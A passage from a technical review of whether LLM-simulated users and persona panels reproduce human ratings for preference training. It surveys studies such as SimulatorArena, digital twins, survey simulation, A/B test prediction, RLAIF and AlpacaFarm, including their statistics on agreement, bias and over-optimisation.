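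Castricato and colleagues also compared the models' role-play with people's. They recruited 80 participants and assigned four to each of 20 personas. Every participant answered 10 questions as their persona would, and the majority answer of three participants counted as the human answer. GPT-4's kappa with the human answers was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which would mean 80–90% agreement if the answer options were equally common. Two other language models, Llama-3 70B and Mistral Large, apparently matched the human answers more closely than GPT-4, which produced the labels.

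These kappas are much higher than anything in the OpinionQA test, but they measure only whether people and models draw similar conclusions from the same text. The participants were imitating a description, just as GPT-4 was, and there was no real individual who could say that both were wrong. Agreement of this kind guarantees little about accuracy. In the OpinionQA test, the crowdworkers and GPT-4 were about equally accurate, and each got more than a third of the real answers wrong. The way the pairs were made probably raised agreement further. If GPT-4 rewrites an answer for a keen angler and mentions fishing, anyone can see which version the angler is supposed to like, much as in the Reddit set.

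This weakness extends beyond one dataset. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviews 63 studies that use synthetic personas and finds that 27 target an undifferentiated general population. Only 22 explicitly discuss whether their personas are representative. Researchers can't test whether a persona gives the same verdict as an individual if it doesn't stand for anyone in particular.

### Standing in for a user in a conversation

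Choosing between two finished answers is a fairly simple task. In a conversation, the simulated user's messages also affect what the assistant does, so small differences from the real person's behaviour can change the outcome.

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, collected 909 conversations between 107 crowdworkers and nine assistants, 450 on maths problems and 459 on writing a document. Conversations averaged more than 20 minutes, and at the end the worker rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the worker in a new conversation with the same assistant about the same problem or topic. A separate copy of GPT-4o rated the new conversation by the criteria the workers had used. Dou and colleagues compared this rating with the worker's, after adjusting for how generously each worker tended to rate.

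The design tests whether the simulated user and the rating model together give the same score as the person. Because the person and the rating model judged different conversations, these are not validated interactions for the simulated user by the definition used here.

The simplest simulators received only the user's goal and background. One of them reasoned before each message and wrote about 90 words at a time in maths tutoring, where real users wrote about 16. Another version specified a range for message length. The profile versions added some or all of the following: what the user already knew or wanted, how the user wrote, and how the user interacted, for example by asking for clarification or giving minimal replies. The table shows the rank correlation with the workers' ratings, first for single conversations and then for the averages of 27 groups, each combining one assistant with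 one difficulty level or document type.

| Simulator | Maths, single | Maths, groups | Documents, single | Documents, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Reasoning and message length | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Reasoning and interaction style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Reasoning and full profile | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

Dou and colleagues report the best group figures, 0.77 and 0.70, as their main result. Each group averages about 16 conversations, so the quirks of individual users largely cancel out. These figures are useful for judging which assistant copes with hard maths problems, but the single-conversation correlations are the relevant measure of whether a simulator reproduces one person's verdict. The best profile raised those correlations from 0.27 to 0.38 in maths (when combined with a length range) and from 0.31 to 0.34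 in document writing.

For documents, a length range alone did as well as the full profile at group level, so much of the profile's contribution there may have come from making the simulator write less. In maths, interaction style added more than length did, but the full profile did worse at group level than interaction style alone. Dou and colleagues checked which traits the simulator displayed and found that it followed the instructions on interaction style less well as the profile grew longer.

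Even the modest gain for single conversations may be overstated, because GPT-4o extracted each profile, including the length of the user's messages, from the same conversation the simulator then replayed. A developer predicting how someone will react to a new assistant has only that person's earlier conversations.

The effect of the simulated user can also be separated from that of the judge. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations instead of the simulated ones, its group-level correlation with the workers was 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents. Replacing the real user with the best simulated one lowered these figures to 0.77 and 0.70, so in document writing, simulating the user reduced agreement more than using GPT-4o as the judge did.

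Workers also differed from one another, which helps put the low single-conversation figures in context. In 186 cases, two workers used the same assistant on the same document topic. Their ratings differed 78.5% of the time, and by more than one point 41.9% of the time. In 35.3% of the 34 such pairs in maths, one worker reached the right final answer and the other did not. With this much variation, no simulator could reach a correlation of 1. It is unknown how close 0.38 is to the highest achievable correlation, because these pairs differ in both the person and the conversation, and no worker rated the same conversation twice.

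In the document results, too, agreement can depend heavily on the measure. When the ratings are averaged for each assistant, the full-profile simulator has a rank correlation of only 0.37 with the workers, but a Pearson correlation, which takes the size of the differences into account, of 0.93. Workers gave seven of the nine assistants almost the same average, between 8.45 and 8.82, and rated the two small Phi-3 models much lower, at 7.45 and 5.92. A simulator that also rates those two much lower gets a high Pearson correlation even if it puts the other seven in the wrong order.

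### When a user objects, and to what

During long working sessions, people rarely rate anything, but they correct the assistant when something bothers them. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns these corrections into lasting rules for coding agents, such as removing temporary files before finishing. They used simulated users to supply the corrections, so they needed to know whether simulated users object when real users would, and for the same reasons.

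The simulator, which works from a profile of the user's preferences and the interaction so far, was tested on 790 moments from the records of five AI researchers. In 357 of them the researcher had corrected the agent, and in 433 comparable moments the researcher had not. The simulator objected in 95.3% of the moments where the researcher had corrected the agent and stayed silent in 94.0% of the others.

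The simulator was much worse at identifying the preference behind a real correction, recovering it in only 66.8% of cases. Out of 100 real corrections, it would object in about 95 and identify the right preference in about 67. In the remaining 28 or so objections, it would identify the wrong preference. An evaluation that counts only objections would miss this error, but a policy trained on the simulator's feedback would learn a rule the user never asked for.

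Zhou and colleagues don't report what random guessing would score compared with the 66.8%. It would presumably score far lower, since a user can object to many different things. They also don't report how well a human would do, and a colleague who saw the same moment as the researcher might also have picked a different fault.

The timing figures depend on how often people make corrections. In the test set, 45% of the moments contained one. If a user corrected the agent in only one moment out of ten and the simulator's error rates stayed the same, then over 1,000 moments the simulator would make about 95 justified corrections and 54 that the user would not have made. More than a third of its corrections would be spurious, compared with about 14% in the test.

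### Which information about a person helps

An obvious remedy for sparse personas is to give the simulator more of the person's history. *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this on PRISM, mostly with the same small language model, Qwen3-4B. The table combines its results with those of Dong and colleagues and with results for the survey personas of Toubia and colleagues. Each row compares a simulator that has more information with one that has less, and only differences within a row are meaningful.

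| Added information | Test | Accuracy with less | Accuracy with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile instead of religion alone | OpinionQA, GPT-4 | 58.8% | 63.4% |
| Full profile instead of religion alone | PRISM, GPT-4 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Person's description of themselves | PRISM, Qwen3-4B | 62.4% | 62.7% |
| Description that a model writes from past interactions | PRISM, Qwen3-4B | 62.4% | 63.2% |
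| Examples from the person's history | PRISM, Qwen3-4B | 62.4% | 63.6% |
| Training on PRISM participants' choices | PRISM, several reward models | 62.4% | 66.2–69.5% |
| Full survey record instead of a summary | Twin-2K-500 | 68.0% | 71.7% |

The three prompting methods add between 0.3 and 1.2 points on PRISM. Zhao and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the smallest gains may be noise. Examples of a person's past choices helped more than the person's self-description, which is at least plausible. The order was the same on CAD, a second collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, where examples raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.9% and self-description gave 38.5%. History seems to help more than self-description, but so far it helps only a little when a developer simply adds it to a small model's prompt.

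Training on real choices helped more. The reward models in the sixth row learned from judgements PRISM participants had made and are designed to adapt to individual users. But part of their advantage doesn't come from adapting to individuals. Skywork-RM, a generic reward model with no information about the user, scored 64.7%, higher than every prompted persona. The best personalised model was less than five points ahead of it, and some of that lead must come from learning how PRISM participants choose in general.

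Training simulators on other people's behaviour in a different setting did not help. Three simulators trained on Humanual, a collection of people's free-text responses, scored between 59.6% and 62.6% on PRISM, compared with 62.4% for the model without this training.

To address the shortage of personal data, Zhao and colleagues trained a model, macro2mind, to predict price movements in prediction markets, where people bet on events. Before each forecast, the model must list the groups of people likely to move the price and work out how each would interpret the news and react to the others. It then simulates individuals without further training. On PRISM it scored 63.3%, about the same as a prompt containing the person's history.

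One good fidelity figure is not enough. When a comparison model was trained on the same market data without these steps, its rank correlation with real ratings rose from 0.54 to 0.65 on OvertonBench, where people rate how well an answer represents their views, but its accuracy on PRISM fell to 53.9%, close to chance.

Training data generated by Macro2mind also improved another model, but apparently not because the data captured what was particular to each person. Zhao and colleagues used Macro2mind to write questions for 600 participants in Twin-2K-500 and answer them as each participant would, based on the persona and the overall distribution of participants' answers. A small model trained on the results improved by 10.4 points on real questions for those participants, from 50.9% to 61.3%. It improved by 15.5 points, from 44.5% to 60.0%, on 100 people who were not in its training data. If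 the gain came mainly from learning about particular people, it should have been larger for the 600, so the model more likely learned how survey participants in general tend to answer.

Detail helped more clearly with the survey records of Toubia and colleagues, perhaps because 500 survey answers are more relevant to further survey questions than a profile is to chatbot replies. For preference data, the closest equivalent would be a record of the person's own choices between answers. The reward models trained on such choices matched individuals best, but only because real people had supplied the labels.

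## Do persona panels reproduce the judgements of groups?

When the reward is a panel's average rating, errors by individual personas don't matter if they cancel out, as they did for Panel A in the sleep example. But personas that run on the same language model share its tendencies, so a whole panel can err in the same direction. Surveys, experiments and A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions on real users) give an idea of how large this shared error is.

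### Digital twins in 19 new studies

A digital twin is a persona built from one real person's record. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them took part. The researchers registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, then answered the same questions.

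Across the 164 outcomes, the twins' average answer differed from the people's average by 0.352 standard deviations. If people's ratings on a 10-point scale had a standard deviation of 2, the panel's average would be off by 0.7 points. Peng and colleagues compare this with the error from asking about 10 people, though their formula gives a number closer to eight. Yet the studies averaged about 700 participants each, and as many twins.

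In the individual results, the personal record added little. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers put people in the right order on a given question.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
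| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The full record helped distinguish between people but hardly brought the personas' answers closer to those people's own answers. A summary a tenth as long did about as well, which would cut the cost of running each persona. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve on GPT-4.1, whose best correlation was 0.232.

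The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer differed by 17.5% of the scale from the answer the same model gave without a persona, and by 25.2% from the answer of the person it represented. A panel of such twins is therefore closer to a generic LLM judge than to a sample of people.

Correlations were higher on questions about how people interact with technology, and lower on questions about politics and on those that ask for a positive or negative evaluation, which is what a rating panel has to give.

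### Survey answers and simple baselines

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared simulated respondents with a lookup table. The table returns the most common answer among real people who share a given combination of traits, such as age, sex and education. The questions came from the General Social Survey of Americans and the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, simulated the respondents from their demographic traits alone.

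On the American questions, the lookup table predicted a person's exact answer 58.9% of the time. The best model matched that figure, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2%. On the world survey, the table scored 38.8% and the best model 27.7%. The models therefore predicted answers from the demographic traits no better than simple counting did. A developer still can't use a lookup table to judge a new chatbot reply, because the table requires real answers to the same question and nobody has rated the reply yet.

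The models came closer to the distribution of answers in the whole population, particularly when they gave a probability for each option instead of one answer per respondent. Chen and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. On the American questions, asking for probabilities reduced the divergence from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. A panel that reports only each persona's favourite response leaves out these probabilities.

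In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi gave models much richer profiles, including people's jobs, finances and trust in institutions. The respondents were working-age Europeans who had answered a 2024 Eurobarometer survey about AI. The table covers two of the study's three indices: general attitudes to AI, and attitudes to specific workplace uses such as recruitment and monitoring. Both run from 1 to 4, and higher scores are more favourable. A spread of 1 means simulated answers vary as much as real ones. The random forest is a conventional statistical model trained on other respondents' real answers.

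| Source | General: correlation | General: spread | General: error in average | Workplace: correlation | Workplace: spread | Workplace: error in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.54 | +0.07 | 0.36 | 0.38 | −0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.38 | 0.85 | −0.02 | 0.37 | 0.81 | −0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.78 | −0.01 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −0.33 |
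| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.37 | 1.33 | −0.18 | 0.29 | 0.56 | −0.69 |

The random forest was best at predicting individuals but lost about half of the variation in their answers. It predicts the average answer for people with a given profile, which removes the differences among them. GPT-4.1 mini predicted individuals less well but kept 85% of the variation in general attitudes and got the average almost right. Variation can also be too high, as it was for Grok, whose answers on general attitudes varied more than people's and were too low on average.

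On workplace uses, all four models were less favourable to AI than the respondents were. By contrast, Peng and colleagues' twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than their human counterparts did. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies differ in models, countries and questions, but a developer can't use a panel's measured bias on one topic to correct its results on another.

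### Why a panel can be both too uniform and too divided

Chen and colleagues found that models exaggerate differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. The same tendency can produce both this error and twins that are too alike, although the two findings seem to conflict.

If a model always gives the most likely answer for a persona's profile, the panel leaves out people who disagree with most of their own group. Suppose 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals favour a policy. Every conservative persona will support it and every liberal persona will oppose it, so a gap of 20 percentage points becomes 100. If the figures are 80% and 60%, all the personas will support the policy and the gap will disappear.

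This can't fully explain the exaggeration, because it persisted when models gave probabilities. The models also seem to misjudge how far groups differ. On one World Values Survey question about whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real education groups differed by less than 5 points, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers for those groups differed by 74 points. Chen and colleagues used Sonnet's single answers to find the group with the most extreme view, and got the wrong group in 50% of American cases and 72% of international ones.

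The Eurobarometer results are somewhat better. For general attitudes and the perceived effects of AI at work, all four models put age groups in nearly the right order, with correlations above 0.98 between real and simulated group averages. But the simulated differences between groups were usually too large, up to 3.4 times the real differences for education.

### Personas written by a model

A developer without records of real people may ask a model to invent personas. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested this with about a million personas and six open models. They built the personas at several levels, starting from census data on age, sex, race and state. At the next level, a model filled in measurable facts such as income and occupation. It then added subjective traits such as political affiliation and leisure preferences, following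 the method Castricato and colleagues used for PERSONA. At the last level, it wrote a free description from the census facts.

Simulated votes moved further from real ones as the model wrote more of each persona. In a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, Llama 3.1 70B wrote details for the personas and then voted as them. Personas based only on census data came closest to the real result. When personas had the most model-written detail, the Democratic candidate won every state. The same shift to the left appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, whose results the model had probably seen in training, and when one model wrote the personas and another voted.

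The same shift appeared outside politics. Personas with more invented detail more often chose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, the humanities over science and engineering, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so it is unclear whether the added detail moved the personas' preferences closer to people's or further away. The descriptions also became more positive and more subjective as the model wrote more, which may partly explain the shift.

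A newer model did not solve the problem. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026), personas with only measurable facts added predicted the winner in five of nine states. They picked the right winner in California, but 98.2% of them voted Democratic and none Republican, compared with real figures of 58.7% and 38.5%.

### Prompts that change more than the treatment

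Panels can predict fairly well which of several changes will have a larger effect. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) cites a comparison by Hewitt and colleagues across 70 American experiments, in which the effects GPT-4 predicted correlated at 0.85 with the real ones but were too large. However, results from well-known experiments may overstate a model's accuracy. Peng and colleagues' digital twins reproduced people's tendency to stick with a preselected option in a classic version of the test, but not in a new one.

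Gui and Toubia identify another source of error in the way people write prompts. They asked roughly 1,000 Americans whether they would buy each of 40 grocery products at a randomly chosen price, between zero and twice the usual price. They put the same question to GPT-4o mini 50 times for each product and price. The share of "yes" answers from people fell as the price rose, but the share from the model rose at first and fell only at higher prices, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

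To find out why, the researchers asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left open. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher values for the price the customer had last paid, the price of the competing product and the time left before the item expired. The researchers had meant to vary only the price, but these other details changed with it.

The prompt could mean either what customers do when a shop happens to charge $2, P(buy | price = $2), or what they would do if somebody set the price to $2 and changed nothing else, P(buy | do(price = $2)). The answers differ, so no model, however capable, can answer both questions correctly from the same prompt.

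Describing the customer's demographics improved the demand curve but did not fix it. Stating the competitor's price caused a new problem by drawing attention to a comparison that many shoppers don't make. In the Coca-Cola example, simulated customers always bought the drink when it cost no more than its competitor and never when it cost more. As Gui and Toubia added more personal traits, the error fell at first and then rose.

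It helped more to tell the model that the price was random and that the customer did not know this. The error fell for every GPT model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still very large. Training the model on real survey answers with the same explanation reduced the error to 0.11 for types of product that were not in the training data.

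The same ambiguity could arise with chatbot replies, which Gui and Toubia did not study. If some personas see a long answer to the question about sleep and others see a short one, the model may infer from the long answer that the user has a serious sleep problem or asked for detail. Its ratings of that answer would then be for a situation the developer did not intend. Including the whole conversation in the prompt reduces this ambiguity.

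### Predicting the winner of an A/B test

A/B tests are the closest of these comparisons to panel feedback on a policy, because they measure which of two versions a population prefers. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (Benomar, Łajewska and colleagues, 2026) simulated 40 past tests of visual designs from online shopping, half measuring clicks and half subscriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 935 personas, which had been derived from shoppers' anonymised behaviour using a separate set of prompts. Each persona looked at screenshots, explained its view and responded to the designs, and the panel's average response determined the predicted winner.

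The panel's accuracy depended heavily on the format of the question. When each persona saw both versions together and rated each from 1 to 10, the panel picked the real winner in 75% of click tests and 80% of subscription tests. When each persona saw and rated the versions separately, accuracy was 40% and 45%. With yes-or-no questions about both versions together, it was 45% and 80%.

The next table uses the paired ratings throughout and varies the source of the personas.

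| Source of the personas | Clicks | Subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| No persona, one model call | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Demographic traits only | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Social science surveys | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Film ratings | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Public online shopping records | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Platform's records, very active shoppers | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Platform's records, representative shoppers | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Personas based on shopping did best overall, and public records were about as useful as the platform's own records. But each column covers only 20 tests, so a single test changes a figure by 5 points, and most of the figures have a standard error of about 10 points. The main result also varies a little. For what appears to be the same panel, the appendix gives values between 0.70 and 0.80 for clicks and between 0.80 and 0.90 for subscriptions.

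Random guessing would be right half the time on average, and would get 15 or more of 20 tests right only about 2% of the time. The panel probably did better than chance, although Benomar and colleagues chose the best of four formats on the same tests, which raises its score. Chance may also be too low a baseline if the new design usually won. The paper doesn't report how often it did, but if it won 14 of the 20 tests, always predicting the new design would score 0.70, only one or two tests behind the panel.

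The baseline without a persona is also weaker than it could be, because it is a single call and can show the two designs in only one order. The 935 personas saw them in random order, so any preference for one position largely averaged out. Asking the plain model many times in both orders would show how much the personas contribute.

Benomar and colleagues selected the 40 tests from more than 90 candidates by removing those without a clear result. In practice, nobody knows beforehand which tests will give a clear result. Benomar and colleagues also found that accuracy on public ratings of books, jokes and films rose with the size of the real difference between two items. A panel is therefore more useful for rejecting plainly worse versions than for choosing between two good responses of similar quality.

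Cutting the panel from 935 personas to 500 changed accuracy by at most two points, even when the 500 were chosen at random. At that size, few errors depend on which personas happen to be in the panel. Most of the remaining errors must come from the model, the prompt or the records, and adding personas would not correct them.

### Which errors cancel between two responses

Preference training uses only the difference between two scores, so some of a panel's errors cancel out. Suppose people rate a plain reply 6.5 on average and an upbeat one 6.0. The table shows the effect of four hypothetical errors.

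| Ratings | Plain | Upbeat | Lead of the plain reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Panel adds 1.5 to everything | 8.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Panel moves every score halfway to 5 | 5.75 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Panel adds 1 to upbeat replies | 6.5 | 7.0 | −0.5 |
| Panel moves halfway to the model's own scores of 6 and 8 | 6.25 | 7.0 | −0.75 |

If a panel scores every reply too high by the same amount, the error cancels when two replies are compared, unless scores reach the top of the scale. The same panel must rate both replies, because two different panels may not be equally generous. If a panel instead moves every score halfway towards the same number, the order of the replies stays the same but the gap between their scores halves. In reinforcement learning, this has the same effect as doubling β, the penalty on moving away from the starting model, so a developer can correct it by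 halving β.

When personas compare two replies, a preference for some feature of one reply doesn't cancel out, and neither does an assumption that only one reply prompts, such as the belief that a longer answer went to a user with a worse problem. If the personas like optimism or environmental virtue more than people do, every comparison that involves those features carries the bias into training.

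The last row of the table is probably closest to what Peng and colleagues observed, since their twins' answers stayed close to those of the model without a persona. If λ is the weight that a persona gives to the person and 1 − λ the weight it gives to the model's own view,

panel's lead = λ × people's lead + (1 − λ) × model's own lead.

The reduced variation is harmless when the model favours neither reply, but when it strongly favours one, the panel's verdict can be the opposite of the human one.

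Asking personas to compare options directly may also remove errors that remain after subtracting one separate rating from another. In the A/B tests, personas' separate ratings of the designs did no better than chance, even though subtraction would have cancelled any constant generosity. Seeing both designs probably gave the personas a common standard. A direct comparison can also mislead if it draws attention to a difference that users would hardly notice, as happened with the competitor's price in the Coca-Cola case.

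### What a minority loses in the average

Averaging favours the majority even when every rater is a real person, but ratings let a minority with strong feelings have more influence than its size alone would give it. Suppose 70 people rate reply A at 7 and reply B at 6, while 30 people find A useless and rate it at 2 and B at 8. B has the higher average, 6.6 to 5.5, although most people prefer A.

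Now suppose the minority's personas prefer the same reply as their human counterparts, but only mildly, rating A 5 and B 6. The panel then prefers A by 6.4 to 6.0. This result is wrong even though every persona chose the same reply as its human counterpart, because the personas understate how strongly the minority objects to A.

A panel that counts choices instead of averaging ratings can overstate the majority's share. If people split 70 to 30 but the panel splits 95 to 5, the Bradley–Terry reward gap rises from 0.85 to 2.94, so training favours the majority's choice more than three times as strongly.

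The errors also affect some groups more than others. Peng and colleagues' twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. A good average score may not show this. In the A/B tests, the panel of very active shoppers predicted clicks better than the representative panel, even though it contained hardly any renters, younger people or people without a college education. A developer who checks only which panel predicts best overall could therefore choose one that largely leaves these groups out.

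Reporting each group's average would make a minority visible, but Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the panel may show a stereotype of the minority instead of its members' actual views. The developer would need ratings from real members to find out what they want.

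## Policies trained on human labels and on model labels

Agreement figures predict the quality of a policy only roughly. The direct test is to train the same starting model once on human labels and once on simulated ones, then ask people which model's responses they prefer. Few researchers have done this, and most of them took the simulated labels from a generic LLM judge, so their results are only indirect evidence about personas. The results may still be relevant, because Peng and colleagues' digital twins often answered much as the same model did without a persona.

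### The same pairs with two sets of labels

Lee and colleagues ran the test on three tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used 92,000 comparisons that OpenAI had collected from human raters. For helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, they used Anthropic's human preference data, with over 40,000 training examples per task. PaLM 2 Large then labelled the same pairs. The reward models and policies were all versions of PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model than the labeller.

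Training produces many versions of a policy, and researchers must choose one. Lee and colleagues took four versions with high rewards, used a language model to compare each version's answers with the starting model's, and read about a dozen examples themselves. They therefore relied partly on a language model to select even the policy trained on human labels.

Human evaluators ranked the policies' answers to each prompt, without ties. The trained policies' summaries averaged about 160 characters, compared with 132 for the starting model. People often prefer longer answers, so Lee and colleagues also estimated what the win rates would be if the answers were equally long.

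| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| Model labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Length accounts for more than half of the apparent gain on summaries, but it affects both trained policies about equally.

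For harmless dialogue, evaluators judged each answer separately. They rated 64% of the starting model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 88% for the policy trained on model labels. The difference between the two trained policies was statistically significant, so human labels do not always set an upper limit on how well simulated feedback can perform. However, a policy that refused every request would score 100% on this measure, and the evaluators did not rate how useful the harmless answers were.

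Policies with equal win rates can have different faults. When Lee and colleagues read the summaries, they noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, while the one trained on model labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. But a blind rating of 70 examples found no significant difference.

In these results, label agreement was also only a loose predictor of policy quality. A better prompt raised the labeller's agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and evaluators preferred the resulting policy 59% of the time. But when PaLM 2 XS did the labelling, agreement dropped by about fifteen points to 62.7%, while the policy's win rate against the starting model dropped only from 71% to 68%.

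The small model was more useful when it rated answers directly during training. On summaries, the policy trained on these ratings beat the starting model 74% of the time and the policy trained on the small model's labels 60% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model on human and model labels together. The resulting policy beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy based on human labels alone, and it won 48% of direct comparisons between the two. Neither result shows a benefit from the added model labels.

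### What a non-significant difference leaves open

Lee and colleagues describe the two policies as equally preferred because the win rates in direct comparisons did not differ significantly from 50%. The data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with one that a developer would care about.

With n independent comparisons, the 95% interval around a win rate near 50% is roughly plus or minus 98/√n percentage points. For 500 comparisons, a result of 50% has an interval from 45.6% to 54.4%. If people actually preferred the human-label policy by 53 to 47, a study would need about 2,200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Lee and colleagues spread their roughly 2,000 prompts over three tasks and several policies. Having three raters judge the same answers also gives less information than having them judge answers to three different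 prompts.

A small study can easily miss a real difference, so finding none doesn't prove equivalence. To show equivalence, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they can accept, for example 5 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the win rate lies between 45% and 55%. With 500 comparisons, a win rate of 50% would meet this standard, but the 52% that Lee and colleagues found for helpful dialogue would not, because its interval would run from 47.6% to 56.4%.

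### A simulated crowd for testing methods

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm so that researchers could compare training methods on cheap simulated labels before paying for human ones. This works if the methods rank in the same order with both kinds of labels.

Of the 13 annotators in the simulated crowd, five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differ in format and number of examples, and two ask the model to prefer long or short answers. None of the prompts describes a person. Without added noise, the crowd agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human rater.

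For training, the simulator also flips a quarter of the labels at random. If 80% of the crowd's labels favour an answer, it wins 65% of the time after the flips (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25). The flips bring the share closer to 50% without reversing the preference.

Dubois and colleagues started from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and collected human and simulated labels on 10,000 prompts. The simulated crowd evaluated the policies trained on simulated labels, and people evaluated those trained on human labels. The scores are win rates against Davinci003 on 805 instructions.

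| Method | Simulated labels, simulated evaluation | Human labels, human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Sample 1,024 answers, return the one with the highest reward | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Fine-tune on the highest-reward answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Fine-tune on 52,000 example answers, no preference labels | 39.2% | 40.7% |
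| Starting model, 10,000 example answers, no preference labels | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tune on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.94. Dubois and colleagues report 0.98 as their main result, but that includes finished systems such as GPT-4, for which only the evaluator changes. Only four of the six methods in the table learn from preference labels. They ranked in the same order both times, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The test also can't show whether good methods do badly in simulation, because Dubois and colleagues left two methods out of the human evaluation after those methods had done badly in development.

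A separate test asked whether simulated labels could replace human ones. People compared policies trained on each kind of label with Davinci003.

| Policy | Win rate in human evaluation |
|---|---|
| PPO, human labels | 55% |
| PPO, labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO, noisy simulated crowd | 43% |

Training on labels from the crowd that ranked the methods well did not improve the policy at all. Labels from a single GPT-4 judge produced about half of the gain from human labels. Each win rate has a standard error of almost 2 points, so the gap between 50% and 55% is only about two standard errors. The runs also differed in their KL penalty β, which Dubois and colleagues set to 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones.

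AlpacaFarm adds noise on purpose, whereas a persona panel that averages many ratings removes most of it, so a panel might still work where the noisy crowd failed. But a panel that faithfully reproduces people's disagreements won't necessarily train a better policy than one consistent judge.

### Why noisy labels lead to over-optimisation

A policy is over-optimised when its reward keeps rising but people like its answers less and less. With human labels, PPO's win rate peaked after 40 to 80 of the 390 training steps and then fell. Dubois and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with the noisy simulated crowd. They did not see it with the single GPT-4 judge, so a researcher who relied on that judge would have trained for much too long.

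A reward model learns from a limited number of labels, and some patterns in them are accidental. Suppose people don't care whether an answer ends with a question. In 200 pairs where only one of the two answers ends with a question, that answer might win 107 times by chance, which would give ending with a question a reward advantage of log(107/93) = 0.14. Suppose also that clear answers beat muddled ones 80% of the time, which gives clarity a real advantage of log(80/20) = 1.39.

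If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, clear answers win only 65% of the time and their advantage shrinks to 0.62, while accidental advantages stay about as large as before. To push the policy towards clarity as strongly as with clean labels, the developer has to lower β by a factor of 2.2, which also makes the push towards closing questions 2.2 times as strong. Eventually the policy gains more reward from accidental advantages than from better answers.

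The single GPT-4 judge was much more consistent, with labels that differed from its own majority verdict about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy crowd. The reward model could therefore learn its preferences quite accurately. But GPT-4 also evaluated the results, so if it had a preference that people don't share, training would reward answers that matched that preference and evaluation would score them higher. The steadily rising win rate shows only that the answers increasingly matched GPT-4's preferences.

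When Dubois and colleagues removed the random flips but kept all 13 annotators, the over-optimisation disappeared from the simulation, so varied prompts and models were not enough to reproduce it. A varied persona panel whose members answer consistently may therefore also not reveal when training has gone too far.

### Preferred more often, but less often satisfactory

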